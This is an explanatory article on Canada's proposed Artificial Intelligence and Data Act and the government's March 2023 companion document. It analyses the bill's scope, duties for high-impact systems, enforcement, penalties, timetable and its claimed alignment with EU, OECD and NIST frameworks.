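# The Companion Document to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

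## The 2022 bill and why the government published an explanation of it

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on how private companies build and use artificial intelligence. The federal government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which Parliament never passed. In March 2023, while the House of Commons was still debating the bill, the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), published a companion document. It explained in plain language how AIDA would work once the government had written the detailed rules that the bill called for. Without those rules, the bill's main terms had no fixed meaning. At the time, the companion document was the fullest official account of what would have been Canada's first AI law.

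### Bill C-27 and AIDA's place in it

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry introduced Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, on 16 June 2022. Most of it concerned privacy. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022) describe the bill's three new statutes in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, a Library of Parliament guide. Part 1 contained the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, meant to replace the rules on businesses' use of personal information that Parliament had adopted in 2000. Part 2 would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. Part 3 was AIDA, and a short fourth part dealt with when the bill would take effect.

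The government had introduced an earlier version of the privacy parts in November 2020 as Bill C-11, which died when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021. AIDA had no earlier version. In the critical study *Regulating AI in Canada*, Scassa (2023), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, writes that it surprised many because the government had neither consulted on it nor discussed it in public. Six months before the bill, the prime minister's letter of instructions to the minister had mentioned AI only in connection with technical standards, international coordination and support for research.

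AIDA was short, at 41 sections. Its first and longest part dealt with businesses that design, develop, make available or operate AI systems, and it placed the heaviest duties on those responsible for "high-impact systems". Businesses responsible for such systems would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm or of "biased output", meaning output that treats people adversely and without justification on a ground of discrimination barred by the Canadian Human Rights Act. They would also have had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister of serious problems. The second part created criminal offences, such as releasing a system knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, if the harm then occurred. The third part let the government choose one or more dates for the Act to come into force.

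Many AI systems in Canada would have fallen outside AIDA. Its stated purpose was to regulate "international and interprovincial trade and commerce" in AI systems, wording that reflects the limits of federal power, since the provinces govern commerce within their own borders. On Scassa's reading, whether the Act applied to most businesses would presumably have depended on whether they had Canadian customers outside the province or country where they were headquartered. That would have covered a foreign company selling into Canada but not a firm whose clients were all in its own province.

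The bill also largely excluded the public sector. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces section 3 in full. The section exempted federal government institutions. It also exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals-intelligence agency. The government could have added the heads of other federal or provincial bodies to that list by regulation. A company selling AI to an ordinary government department might still have owed duties as the supplier, Scassa notes, but the department using the system would have owed none.

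### What the bill left to regulation

A Canadian Act often sets out duties and powers and leaves the detail to regulations, which are binding rules that the government makes later under the Act's authority. Department of Justice Canada's *How new laws and regulations are created* explains that this is usually because legislators could hardly deal with every detail of every law themselves. Most regulations come from the Governor in Council, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *List of regulations*; in practice, this is the cabinet, with the Governor General's formal approval. Government lawyers examine the text, which is then registered and published in the *Canada Gazette*, the official journal. Government of Canada's *The legal framework for regulations* states that a regulation must stay within the authority that the Act grants and must not conflict with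 the Act or widen it.

Bills commonly need regulations, but AIDA relied on them unusually heavily. Scassa went through the bill clause by clause and listed what the minister or the cabinet would still have to decide. The main items appear below, beside the duties and powers in the bill's text.

| Subject | In the bill's text | Left to regulation |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact systems | Those responsible for an AI system must assess whether it is high-impact | The criteria for "high-impact", and how to carry out the assessment |
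| Measures against risk | Those responsible for a high-impact system must identify, assess and mitigate risks, and monitor the results | How firms must establish and monitor these measures |
| Reports of harm | They must notify the minister if use of the system causes, or is likely to cause, "material harm" | What counts as material harm, and how to give notice |
| Audits | The minister may order an audit on reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules | The qualifications an auditor needs |
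| Administrative monetary penalties (fines that a regulator imposes without a prosecution) | Their purpose is to promote compliance and not to punish | Which breaches attract them, how serious each breach is, the amounts, the procedure and any appeals |

In 2022, a company that sold software for scoring loan applicants could have read all of AIDA without learning whether the bill's main duties applied to it, because the text left out the criteria that would trigger most of them. The bill did state the maximum fine a court could impose for neglecting those duties, which Charland and colleagues give as $10 million or 3% of the company's global revenue, whichever was greater.

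The government's own lawyers faced the same difficulty. In November 2022 the justice minister tabled the customary statement on whether the bill respected the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, published as Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022). For the privacy half of the bill, the department could cite a cap on administrative penalties and statutory criteria for setting them, but for AIDA it could cite only a power to make such rules. It added that the future rules would have to meet Charter standards.

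### The document of March 2023

The law firm Gowling WLG attributed most of the confusion about AIDA to the bill's reliance on later regulations to define which systems it covered and what it required of them. The companion document addressed this uncertainty, and a commentary from another law firm, BLG's *The AIDA companion document* (2023), called it particularly helpful for that reason.

BLG dates the companion document's publication to 14 March 2023, but most other accounts give 13 March, including those by Gowling, Digital Policy Alert (*Published Companion Document for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*) and Thompson (2023), writing for the law firm Dentons (*Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*). The bill was then at second reading, when the House of Commons debates a bill in principle. It had reached committee by 24 April, according to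 openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, so members of Parliament had the explanation for about six weeks before detailed study could begin.

That timing fits the purpose ISED gave. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, holds an unofficial copy of the full text, *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. In it, ISED calls the document a roadmap that should build understanding among the public and interested parties and "support Parliamentary consideration of the Bill". Barry Sookman (2023), a technology lawyer and critic of AIDA, thought the department had produced an "information and marketing document" to calm members of Parliament who feared they were looking at "a shell of a bill". Sookman's description is close to ISED's own statement that the document "aims to reassure Canadians".

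The companion document had no legal force, because Parliament had not voted on it and the cabinet had not made it under any Act. If AIDA had passed, the Act would have limited what the regulations could contain, and nothing would have obliged a later minister to follow the explanation of March 2023. ISED accordingly wrote of what the government "intends" or "considers", and of measures that "could" apply. The document is therefore good evidence of what officials had in mind in early 2023, but weaker evidence of the rules firms would eventually have faced.

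The Companion Document was also selective in describing AIDA's scope. It mentioned the limit to international and interprovincial trade once, in passing, and its main text did not mention the exclusions for government, defence and security bodies. A reader who relied on it alone would have overestimated AIDA's reach.

ISED has since marked the web page as archived, according to Longterm Wiki's *Government of Canada AIDA Companion Document*. Its shorter overview, *Bill C-27 summary*, is also archived and has a notice saying that archived pages remain online for reference, research or record-keeping and have not been updated since they were archived.

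### Two audiences

ISED wrote for two groups with nearly opposite worries. The first was the general public, which it described as interested in AI but concerned about harm. It cited survey findings that nearly two-thirds of respondents believed AI could harm society and 71% believed it could be trusted if public authorities regulated it. The figures came from ISED's *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the report of the Public Awareness Working Group. The group belonged to the government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and, according to ISED's *Public Awareness Working Group* page, had a mandate to look for ways to raise public awareness and foster trust in AI.

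The figures support ISED's more modest point, that many Canadians saw regulation as a condition of trusting AI. They are weaker evidence of support for the bill itself, because someone who would trust AI under public regulation has endorsed regulation in general, and nobody had yet written the bill's rules. In the main text, ISED also gave neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions.

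The second audience was AI researchers and companies. ISED acknowledged their fear that regulation would be inflexible or would "unfairly stigmatize their field of work", and assured them that the aim was "not to entrap good faith actors or to chill innovation". It wrote that the target was the most powerful uses of the technology that posed a risk of harm. ISED had its own stake in this audience, because the minister who would have enforced AIDA was also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. It noted that Canada had more than 850 AI start-ups and that the federal government had committed $568 million to its national AI strategy.

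The bill gave this assurance some backing. A business charged with breaching its duties could have escaped conviction by proving due diligence, meaning that it had taken proper care to prevent the breach. But much of what a well-meaning developer wanted to know depended on how the government would define high-impact systems, as did the promise to the public that risks would not "fall through the cracks" of existing law. A broader definition would have reassured the public but worried developers, and ISED could reassure both only while the definition remained unsettled.

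### ISED's case for a new law

ISED accepted that many Canadian laws already applied to AI. Privacy legislation governed the personal information that companies feed into their systems. The department also listed federal statutes on consumer products, food and drugs, vehicle safety and banking, as well as the Criminal Code and federal and provincial human rights law. Some regulators had started to adapt. Health Canada had published principles for developing medical devices based on machine learning, and the federal bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, was revising its guidelines on the risks of relying on models.

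Against this background ISED identified three gaps:

- People harmed by a biased AI system may never know it. Human rights commissions offer redress for discrimination, but a person who is unaware of the discrimination has no reason to complain.
- Many sensitive uses of AI fall under no existing regulator, because regulators follow industries and AI is spread across all of them.
- Canada lacked minimum standards for AI, along with the coordination and expertise to protect people consistently from one field to the next.

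The point about hidden bias is the most persuasive. A job applicant turned down by a screening program sees only the rejection, and a pattern of bias is visible only to someone who can compare many decisions. Scassa, drawing on the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski, adds that even a victim who suspects bias would struggle to prove in court what caused the harm, because of complex software, large datasets and claims of trade secrecy. These difficulties favour checking systems before they go into use, but they do not settle who should do the checking. Scassa suggests that Parliament could instead have given the Canadian Human Rights Commission a more active role. ISED was much vaguer about standards and coordination, asserting that they were needed without describing a case in which the lack of them had done damage.

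The companion document gave three examples of AI going wrong to support its broader claim that such incidents had eroded public trust. A large multinational company's résumé-screening system discriminated against women. An analysis of well-known facial recognition systems found evidence of bias against women and people of colour. And people had used AI to make "deepfakes", fabricated images, audio or video that can injure the person they depict. ISED did not present any of these as a Canadian case. The first two illustrate hidden bias well. The deepfakes fit the rest of the argument less well, because the victim of a fake video often knows about it and ISED did not connect the example to any of the three gaps it identified.

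The department also made an economic argument that without clear standards, consumers find it hard to trust AI and businesses find it hard to show that they are using it responsibly. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were all working on their own rules or principles, and ISED wanted a Canadian framework that would fit with foreign markets.

The reasoning about hidden bias applies to public bodies as much as to companies, but AIDA would not have covered most public bodies. The Treasury Board, which oversees the federal administration, has a separate directive on automated decisions in government. Scassa still considers the exclusions for defence and security bodies far too broad, because they covered everything those bodies do, including recruitment and staff management. In 2020, the Department of National Defence made headlines when it contracted for an AI application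 to help with hiring. AIDA would not have applied to that application, even though ISED's first example of harm was a hiring system.

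## March 2023: which AI systems would be covered, and what firms would have to do

ISED still did not define "high-impact system", the term that triggered most of AIDA's duties, in the companion document. In the text that AGORA holds, the department instead listed seven considerations that would be "among the key factors" in deciding:

- evidence of risks to health and safety, or of a risk to human rights, from either the system's intended purpose or its unintended consequences
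- the severity of the potential harm
- the scale of use
- the nature of any harm that had already occurred
- how far practical or legal reasons prevented people from opting out of the system
- imbalances of economic or social circumstances, or the age of the people affected
- how adequately another law already regulated the risks

ISED said that leaving the criteria to regulation would let the government identify the right systems precisely, keep the criteria compatible with foreign frameworks such as the EU AI Act, and update them as the technology advanced. Ease of updating is the strongest reason, since the cabinet can change a regulation without going back to Parliament. Precision is a weaker one, because an Act can also contain a precise list. In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) proposed defining high-impact systems by listed classes of use instead.

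The seven factors had no weights or thresholds. A music recommendation service with millions of listeners would rank high on scale and low on severity, and its users could easily leave. Whether it was high-impact would depend on how the regulations weighted these factors. Yet every business responsible for an AI system would have had to decide whether the system was high-impact and record its reasons. BLG points out that a developer and the customer operating its system would each have to assess it. It was unclear when they would have to do so, or what would happen if they disagreed.

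### Four types of system "of interest"

ISED also described four types of system that interested the government because of their potential impact.

Screening systems help decide who gets a job or a service such as credit. ISED associated them with discrimination and economic harm, particularly for women and other historically marginalised groups.

Biometric systems use data about people's bodies to identify them remotely or to predict their characteristics, psychology or behaviour. ISED saw these systems as a threat to mental health and autonomy. Thompson objected that neither the bill nor the companion document defined "biometric", and that the description could cover a social media filter that playfully predicts a user's future career.

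The third type was systems that can influence human behaviour at scale. ISED's example was online content recommendation, which it said could harm psychological and physical health. Thompson thought this wording broad enough to include song and film recommendations.

The fourth and last type was systems critical to health and safety, and ISED's examples were self-driving vehicles and systems that decide which patients to treat first. These could cause direct physical harm, and could also produce biased results if nobody dealt with the risks. Sookman's April 2023 summary lists deepfakes as the fourth type instead, but ISED mentioned them only as an example of harm that had damaged public trust.

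ISED said only that the four types were "of interest" and did not commit the government to regulating them. It planned to consult, after the bill passed, on which systems should count as high-impact. Burns, Gittens and colleagues, writing for the law firm Bennett Jones, went further than the text by listing the four types under the heading "Example High-Impact AI Systems".

The list is also hard to reconcile with ISED's factors. Sookman observed that self-driving vehicles and medical triage already fell under federal or provincial regulation. If adequate coverage by another law counted against high-impact status, the case for exclusion might have been strongest for the systems most likely to cause physical injury. ISED did not explain how it would resolve this.

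### Harm and biased output

The duties for high-impact systems concerned harm and biased output. The Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), the text of AIDA as introduced, defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. ISED added that a harm could spread across a group, which would make it more severe, and that children and other vulnerable people might need specific protection. But the definition still required harm to individuals, so damage to public debate, for instance, would have counted only if it also injured particular people in one of the listed ways.

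The bill addressed collective harm mainly through its rules on biased output, which would have required businesses to look for bias in advance instead of waiting for individuals to complain. The bill's definition of biased output covered both direct and indirect discrimination, but only if the discrimination was unjustified. It also excluded output meant to reduce a group's disadvantages, as McMillan's *ISED Releases Companion to Proposed AI Law* (2023) notes.

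ISED explained "unjustified" with an example about credit. Income often correlates with race and gender, but it is also relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. A difference in outcomes could therefore be justified if it was unavoidable given the real-world factors behind the decision. A system could not use proxies for race or gender as signs of creditworthiness. ISED also would not have accepted a system that amplified the correlation between income and race or gender, or that produced unfair results for specific individuals on a prohibited ground.

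Suppose a lender's system gives the same score to any two applicants with the same income and repayment record. Women may still receive lower scores on average because they earn less on average, and that gap could be justified. Now suppose the system also uses shopping habits, and scores a woman below a man with the same income and record because her purchases resemble those of other women. The system is then using her purchases as a proxy for gender, which makes its output biased.

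Real systems would be harder to classify. A lender would have to measure a correlation before it could tell whether a system amplified it, and ISED did not propose a way to measure it. McMillan adds that bias is often difficult to detect in machine-learning systems whose decisions are hard to interpret. The bill also let the cabinet decide by regulation what counted as justification, so a lender could not have relied on the credit example.

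### Duties at each stage

ISED set out principles that would guide the regulations on high-impact systems, under six headings:

- **Human oversight and monitoring:** the people running a system can supervise it meaningfully, which requires a suitable level of interpretability and regular measurement of its output.
- **Transparency:** the public gets enough information to understand a system's capabilities, limitations and potential impacts.
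- **Fairness and equity:** developers build systems with an awareness of possible discrimination and act to reduce it.
- **Safety:** businesses assess in advance what harm a system could do, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce the risk.
- **Accountability:** organisations have internal rules for meeting their legal obligations, and document what they do.
- **Validity and robustness:** a system performs consistently with its objectives and remains stable in varied circumstances.

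The department then suggested measures that "could" apply to four regulated activities. BLG's table *Summary of regulatory requirements under AIDA* groups the expectations similarly.

| Activity | What it includes | Measures ISED suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Setting the system's objectives, data needs and methods | Assess the initial risks and decide whether AI is appropriate at all; address bias from the choice of datasets; decide how interpretable the system must be |
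| Development | Processing data; training, modifying and testing the system | Document datasets and models; evaluate the system and retrain it if necessary; build in human oversight; document appropriate uses and limitations |
| Making available for use | Deploying a working system, whether by sale, through an online interface for other software or by public release | Keep evidence of compliance with the design and development requirements; inform users about datasets, limitations and appropriate uses; assess the risks of the method of release |
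| Managing operations | Supervising, starting, stopping and adjusting the system in use | Log and monitor output as appropriate; ensure human oversight; intervene when needed |

A business would have had to meet the design and development requirements before anyone could use the system. The bill would also have required the supplier of a high-impact system to publish a description of its intended use and the operator to publish a description of its actual use, so a reader could in principle compare the two.

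ISED promised to keep these obligations proportionate. A firm's monitoring duties would depend on how much influence it had over the risk, so a developer with no practical way to track a system after delivery would have to do less monitoring than the operator. ISED did not expect small firms to have the same governance structures as large ones, or individual employees to be responsible for the whole business's obligations.

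The bill imposed the duty to identify, assess and mitigate risks in the same words on everyone who designed, developed, supplied or operated a high-impact system, so this division of labour would have had to come from the regulations. Sookman argued that assurances about "appropriate" measures and "proportionate" responsibilities gave "scant real insight" into the rules to come. The criticism is fair for anyone trying to estimate costs, although the table at least shows which records a firm could sensibly have started keeping.

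Under AIDA, any business using anonymised data (data with identifying details removed) to build or run an AI system would have needed measures governing how it anonymised and managed that data, even if the system was not high-impact. BLG notes that the companion document did not explicitly address this requirement.

### Open-source models and general-purpose systems

Researchers often publish a trained model, the component that has learned patterns from data, for others to build on. ISED reasoned that a model alone is not a complete AI system, so distributing one as open-source software would not bring the duties attached to making a system available for use. Those duties would still apply to anyone who released a fully functioning high-impact system, even if it was free and open to all. Research and the development of methods would not in themselves be regulated.

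This line is difficult to draw in practice. BLG cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. People can use it as it stands, which suggests a complete system, but its licence also lets them adapt it with their own data, as they would a model. In *One Step Closer to AI Regulations in Canada* (2023), McCarthy Tétrault asks who would have counted as a "researcher", and whether a company such as Meta would have benefited when it published its language model Llama. ISED's reasoning about incomplete systems would apply to Meta as much as to a university, but its wording about researchers makes this uncertain. The bill itself contained no open-source exemption to settle the matter.

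The Companion Document covered general-purpose systems only briefly. ISED described them as systems that generate text, audio or video and suit many contexts. Because end users have little influence over how these systems function, developers would need to document and address risks of bias or harmful content.

ISED did not say whether such systems were high-impact, although most of the duties depended on that classification. As McCarthy Tétrault observed, the four types of system of interest to the government did not specifically include generative AI such as ChatGPT, yet the later passage suggested that some of it might qualify. A chatbot developer could reasonably have concluded that the government expected something from it, but could not have concluded that the regulations would cover its product.

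### A system built by several parties

ISED worked through a case to show how responsibility would pass along a chain of development.

A university researcher who publishes a model that others can use to build AI systems would have no duties or liability under AIDA, because the activity is not commercial and the model alone is not a complete system.

Firm A trains the model on data under its control, turns it into a high-impact system and puts it on the market. It would have to meet the requirements for developing a system and making it available. ISED's examples were testing the system, ensuring that the measures for safe and fair operation were in place, and giving documentation to the firms that bought it. If Firm A failed to meet these requirements, it could face penalties. If it released the system knowing that serious harm was likely, it could face criminal prosecution, though the bill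 made this a crime only if the harm then occurred.

Firm B uses the system in its own business. It must check that its use is appropriate given the risks and limitations Firm A documented, monitor the system, and publish a description of it. If the system causes harm, Firm B is liable only if it failed in its duties as operator. If Firm B showed reckless disregard for other people's safety, prosecutors could charge it under the existing Criminal Code. AIDA's own crimes of causing harm or loss covered making an AI system available, not operating one.

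The case shows that firms would have been liable under AIDA for failing to take the required care, not for harm alone. If Firms A and B had both met their obligations and the system had still injured someone, neither would have broken AIDA's regulatory rules. Even if a firm was at fault, the injured person would have had no right to sue under AIDA. Thompson noted that AIDA lacked this right, while the privacy part of Bill C-27 included one.

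ISED chose an easy example for the first step, because the researcher was not acting commercially and was publishing an incomplete system. A company that releases a model to attract customers can argue only that the model is incomplete.

### Who would enforce the Act

The minister would have administered and enforced the regulatory part of AIDA. If a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output, the minister could demand the firm's records. The minister could order an audit of a firm suspected of breaking the rules, at the firm's expense, and then require the firm to fix the problems the audit reported. The minister could also publish information about breaches or dangers. If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the firm to stop using or supplying it. The minister could file any of these orders in the Federal Court, making them enforceable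 as orders of that court. Sookman objected that the bill provided no way to appeal them.

An AI and Data Commissioner would have supported the minister. ISED described a centre of expertise that would start with education and assistance and later take on compliance and enforcement. The Commissioner would also have coordinated with other regulators and studied the systemic effects of AI. ISED said that writing the role into law would separate it from the department's other activities.

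The bill guaranteed much less. It provided that the minister "may designate" a senior official of the department as Commissioner, so the minister could have left the post empty. The Commissioner would have had only the powers the minister delegated. ISED argued that the same minister should direct both policy and enforcement because early enforcement decisions would shape policy in a fast-changing field. That is a reason for coordination, but it does not make the Commissioner independent, and the arrangement later became one of the main disputes over the bill.

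### Penalties, offences and crimes

ISED described three ways of dealing with misconduct. The regulator could impose an administrative monetary penalty for a breach. More serious breaches could lead to prosecution for a regulatory offence, for example if a firm still refused to comply after a ministerial order. The third way was for what ISED called "true crimes", which require a guilty state of mind.

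For both kinds of offence, prosecutors would have had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada would have decided independently whether to prosecute. The minister could have referred cases to it but could not have chosen whom to charge or used regulatory powers to investigate the true crimes.

The bill created three of these crimes:

- possessing or using personal information to build or run an AI system, knowing or believing that someone had obtained it unlawfully, for example through a data breach
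- making an AI system available while knowing that it is likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or being reckless about that likelihood, if its use then causes such harm or damage
- making an AI system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, if its use then causes that loss

ISED wrote that these crimes covered only "knowing or intentional behaviour", which was narrower than the bill. Recklessness was enough for the crime of causing serious harm, as ISED acknowledged in its list of the offences. The crimes applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. Their definitions did not depend on future regulations, which made them the most complete part of the bill.

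The maximum punishments in the Government of Canada's text were as follows. The maximum fine for a company was the greater of the two amounts, with revenue measured worldwide.

| Route | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative monetary penalty | Left to regulation | Left to regulation |
| Regulatory offence | $10 million or 3% of revenue | A fine at the court's discretion |
| True crime | $25 million or 5% of revenue | A fine at the court's discretion, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |

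These limits applied to conviction on indictment, the procedure for more serious cases. Under the simpler summary procedure, a company's maximum was $5 million or 2% of revenue for a regulatory offence and $20 million or 4% for a true crime. McMillan and McCarthy Tétrault both cited the $25 million figure when discussing the burden on business, but a firm that only neglected its risk assessments faced the lower limit for regulatory offences.

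ISED said that in the first years it would concentrate on education, guidelines and voluntary compliance, and would create the administrative penalties only once the industry and the rules had "sufficiently matured". McCarthy Tétrault expected full enforcement no earlier than 2026 or 2027. Thompson welcomed the time to adjust but warned that Canada had taken the same soft approach to privacy, where meaningful reform of the law took more than two decades.

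The delay would also have left the regulator without administrative penalties, the flexible tool for breaches too serious for advice but too minor for a criminal court. Until the government created them, the regulator could have issued orders to a stubborn firm and publicised its breaches, but a fine would have required a prosecution.

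## March 2023: the timetable and the claim to match European and American frameworks

The time that ISED promised businesses to adjust to AIDA would have started to run only at Royal Assent, the final step by which a Canadian bill becomes law. In AGORA's copy of the companion document, the department set out four phases for the first regulations:

1. six months of consultation on what the regulations should contain
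2. twelve months to draft them
3. three months of consultation on the draft
4. three months for the regulations to come into force

These add up to 24 months. ISED concluded that AIDA would take effect at least two years after Royal Assent, and so "no sooner than 2025".

The 2025 date depended on when Parliament passed the bill. According to Digital Policy Alert, Bill C-27 was still at second reading in the House of Commons when ISED published the companion document. It still had to go through committee study, third reading and the Senate. Even if the bill had passed on the day of publication, the 24 months would have ended in March 2025, so "no sooner than 2025" was correct as a lower limit. As a forecast, it depended on the bill receiving Royal Assent by the end of December 2023, about nine months after publication. The 24 months never began, because the bill died when Parliament was prorogued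 on 6 January 2025, according to AI Safety Gov Tracker.

The two-year delay was also only a plan. The cabinet could set different starting dates for different parts of the Act, so it could have brought the criminal offences into force sooner, since they needed no regulations.

The last phase, of three months, looks the tightest. Sookman took it as time to finalise the regulations, while ISED labelled it "coming into force". Either way, officials would have had to read the comments on the draft, revise it, obtain cabinet approval and publish the result, and businesses would have had to prepare for the final wording, all in that period. ISED's plan to begin with education and voluntary compliance would have eased the pressure.

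ISED's timetable allowed three months for consultation on the draft, but the closing pages of the companion document gave 60 days from its publication in Part 1 of the *Canada Gazette*. A 60-day consultation would bring the total to about 23 months, slightly less than the promised two years. Perhaps the longer figure included time for handling the comments, but ISED did not explain the difference.

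Administrative monetary penalties did not fit into the 24 months at all. ISED wrote that they would need regulations and consultations of their own.

The opening consultation had a heavy agenda. ISED wanted the views of industry, academics, civil society and Canadian communities on:

- which types of system should count as high-impact
- which standards and certifications would show that a system met Canadians' expectations
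- priorities for developing and enforcing the regulations, including the penalties
- the work of the AI and Data Commissioner
- the creation of an advisory committee

Officials would have had six months to gather views on the scope of the law, the evidence of compliance and the regulator's work before drafting began. Six months is a reasonable time to consult on a proposal, but participants would have had no proposed definition to comment on.

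### What ISED claimed about foreign frameworks

ISED described AIDA's fit with foreign frameworks in several places, and the strength of the claim varied. In the most ambitious passage, it wrote that it had designed AIDA's risk-based approach, including "key definitions and concepts", to "reflect and align with evolving international norms". It named three examples:

- the EU AI Act
- the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, which adopted these non-binding principles in 2019
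- the "Risk Management Framework" of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by which ISED evidently meant the institute's AI framework and not its older one for information security

Near the end, ISED wrote more modestly that AIDA aligned with the EU's draft Act "by taking a risk-based approach". It also promised that compatibility with foreign law would be a "key consideration" in writing the regulations, so that Canadian companies could sell abroad more easily.

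Of the three frameworks, only the OECD principles had a settled text when the government introduced AIDA in June 2022. The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its position in March 2023. NIST released its risk management framework on 26 January 2023, after several drafts for public comment, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). ISED could refer to the finished version in the companion document, but only earlier work was available when the bill was drafted.

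### The EU's list of high-risk systems

The Commission's proposal applied most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, much as AIDA did with high-impact ones. A system was high-risk if its use was among those Annex III listed in eight areas, or if it served as a safety component in a product already subject to outside checks, such as a medical device or machinery.

Of ISED's categories, screening systems matched Annex III most closely. The annex covered systems used for recruitment, for decisions on promotion and dismissal, and for assessing people's creditworthiness, except credit-scoring systems that small providers built for their own use.

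ISED's list and Annex III of the EU proposal both covered remote biometric identification, for example by facial recognition. ISED was also interested in biometric systems that infer a person's characteristics, psychology or behaviour, which the proposal treated as high-risk mainly when police or border authorities used them. The final EU Act added emotion recognition and the sorting of people by sensitive traits, which brought it closer to ISED's description.

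The EU relied largely on product law for systems critical to health and safety, though Annex III also listed systems that dispatch emergency services. The final Act added the triage of emergency patients, which resembles one of ISED's two examples. For the other example, self-driving vehicles, the proposal left the requirements almost entirely to vehicle legislation.

ISED was considering going further than the EU's high-risk list on systems that influence behaviour at scale, such as those that recommend online content. Annex III of the Commission's proposal, which set out that list, had no equivalent category. In June 2023, three months after the companion document appeared, the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms. The final Act left them out, although another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires such platforms to assess the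 risks of their recommendations. Both the proposal and the final Act banned certain manipulative systems, but an ordinary video feed would not normally fall under that ban.

The EU went further in other areas. Annex III covered policing, migration and border control, the courts, education, critical infrastructure and access to public benefits, none of which were among ISED's four types. Sookman argued that AIDA would therefore miss what may be the most consequential uses of AI, those in the public sector. Regulations could not have closed most of this gap, because AIDA focused on private business and regulations cannot extend an Act's scope.

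### The NIST framework

ISED's six principles had much in common with the US framework. Under NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a trustworthy AI system should be valid, reliable, safe, transparent, explainable and fair. It should also withstand attacks and failures and protect privacy, and someone should be accountable for it. ISED's principles covered validity, robustness, safety, accountability, transparency and fairness, and mentioned interpretability as part of human oversight.

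Privacy and security are the main omissions. Privacy was left out because another part of Bill C-27 covered it, but ISED gave no reason for leaving out protection against attackers. ISED made human oversight a separate principle, as the EU proposal did, while NIST treats it as part of an organisation's procedures.

The framework also describes four functions through which an organisation handles risk:

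- **Govern:** set up policies and responsibilities that apply throughout.
- **Map:** establish the context in which a system will operate and the risks that come with it.
- **Measure:** assess and track those risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to act on, and act.

ISED's suggested measures fit NIST's functions fairly easily. A firm's internal rules for complying with AIDA would fall under governing, its initial assessment of whether AI was appropriate under mapping, its tests and logs under measuring, and its intervention in a faulty system under managing.

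The NIST framework is voluntary, and organisations of any size in any sector can adopt as much of it as they like, whereas AIDA would have made risk management compulsory for high-impact systems, with fines for neglect. NIST also asks organisations to consider harm to groups, society and the environment, while AIDA's definition of harm covered only individuals. A company that followed the American framework thoroughly would probably have done much of what ISED had in mind, but it could not have known whether it had done enough, because the Canadian regulations did not exist.

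### Sookman's objection

Sookman thought it "simply not accurate" to present AIDA as in line with the EU, the UK and the US, because the three had chosen "dramatically different approaches". The EU set duties for defined categories of system and relied heavily on existing product-safety regimes. The American federal approach was voluntary. The British government wanted existing regulators to apply a flexible, coordinated framework, and confirmed this in a policy paper later in March 2023. AIDA would have put rule-making and enforcement in one department, and Sookman did not find its structure similar to any of the three.

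This describes the structures correctly, and no single Canadian law could have copied all three, but ISED claimed less than that. Countries can share concepts while giving them different legal force. For example, a binding Canadian rule could have required the same bias test that the NIST framework recommends. A firm could then have saved money by using one set of test records in Canada and the United States.

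The promise of access to the EU market was harder to keep. Under the EU proposal, a provider had to show that a high-risk system met EU requirements before selling it there. ISED hoped that foreign markets would recognise Canadian firms "as meeting robust standards", but it described no arrangement under which a European authority would accept Canadian paperwork. Without such an arrangement, a Canadian exporter would have had to satisfy both laws.

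Lawyers who testified on the bill later in 2023 wanted compatibility too. Carole Piovesan of INQ Law told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that witnesses who disagreed about the bill agreed that Canada's rules should be harmonised with those of key jurisdictions (*Evidence*, 2023). At the same hearing, Scott Lamb of Clark Wilson said the high-impact concept was sound and "potentially generally aligned" with the EU's approach, but he objected to leaving its definition to regulations. Nobody could yet check that alignment against the EU's list of uses, because the Canadian definition did not exist.

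### The definition of an AI system

The claim of alignment can be tested more strictly against AIDA's definition of an AI system, which was already in the bill. ISED wrote that this definition "aligns with concepts developed through the OECD" that were also present in the EU AI Act. The whole Act depended on the definition, because the duties and the offences of releasing a harmful AI system would not have applied to a product outside it.

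The bill defined an AI system as technology that processes "data related to human activities" at least partly autonomously, using a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning "or another technique". The system had to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The OECD's 2019 definition also referred to predictions, recommendations, decisions and varying levels of autonomy, so ISED's statement about shared concepts is accurate.

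Unlike AIDA's definition, the OECD's named no techniques and did not limit the type of data. A program that uses vibration readings to predict when a wind turbine will fail is an AI system under the OECD's definition. Its maker could have argued that AIDA did not cover it because the readings had nothing to do with human activities, even if a wrong prediction could injure a worker.

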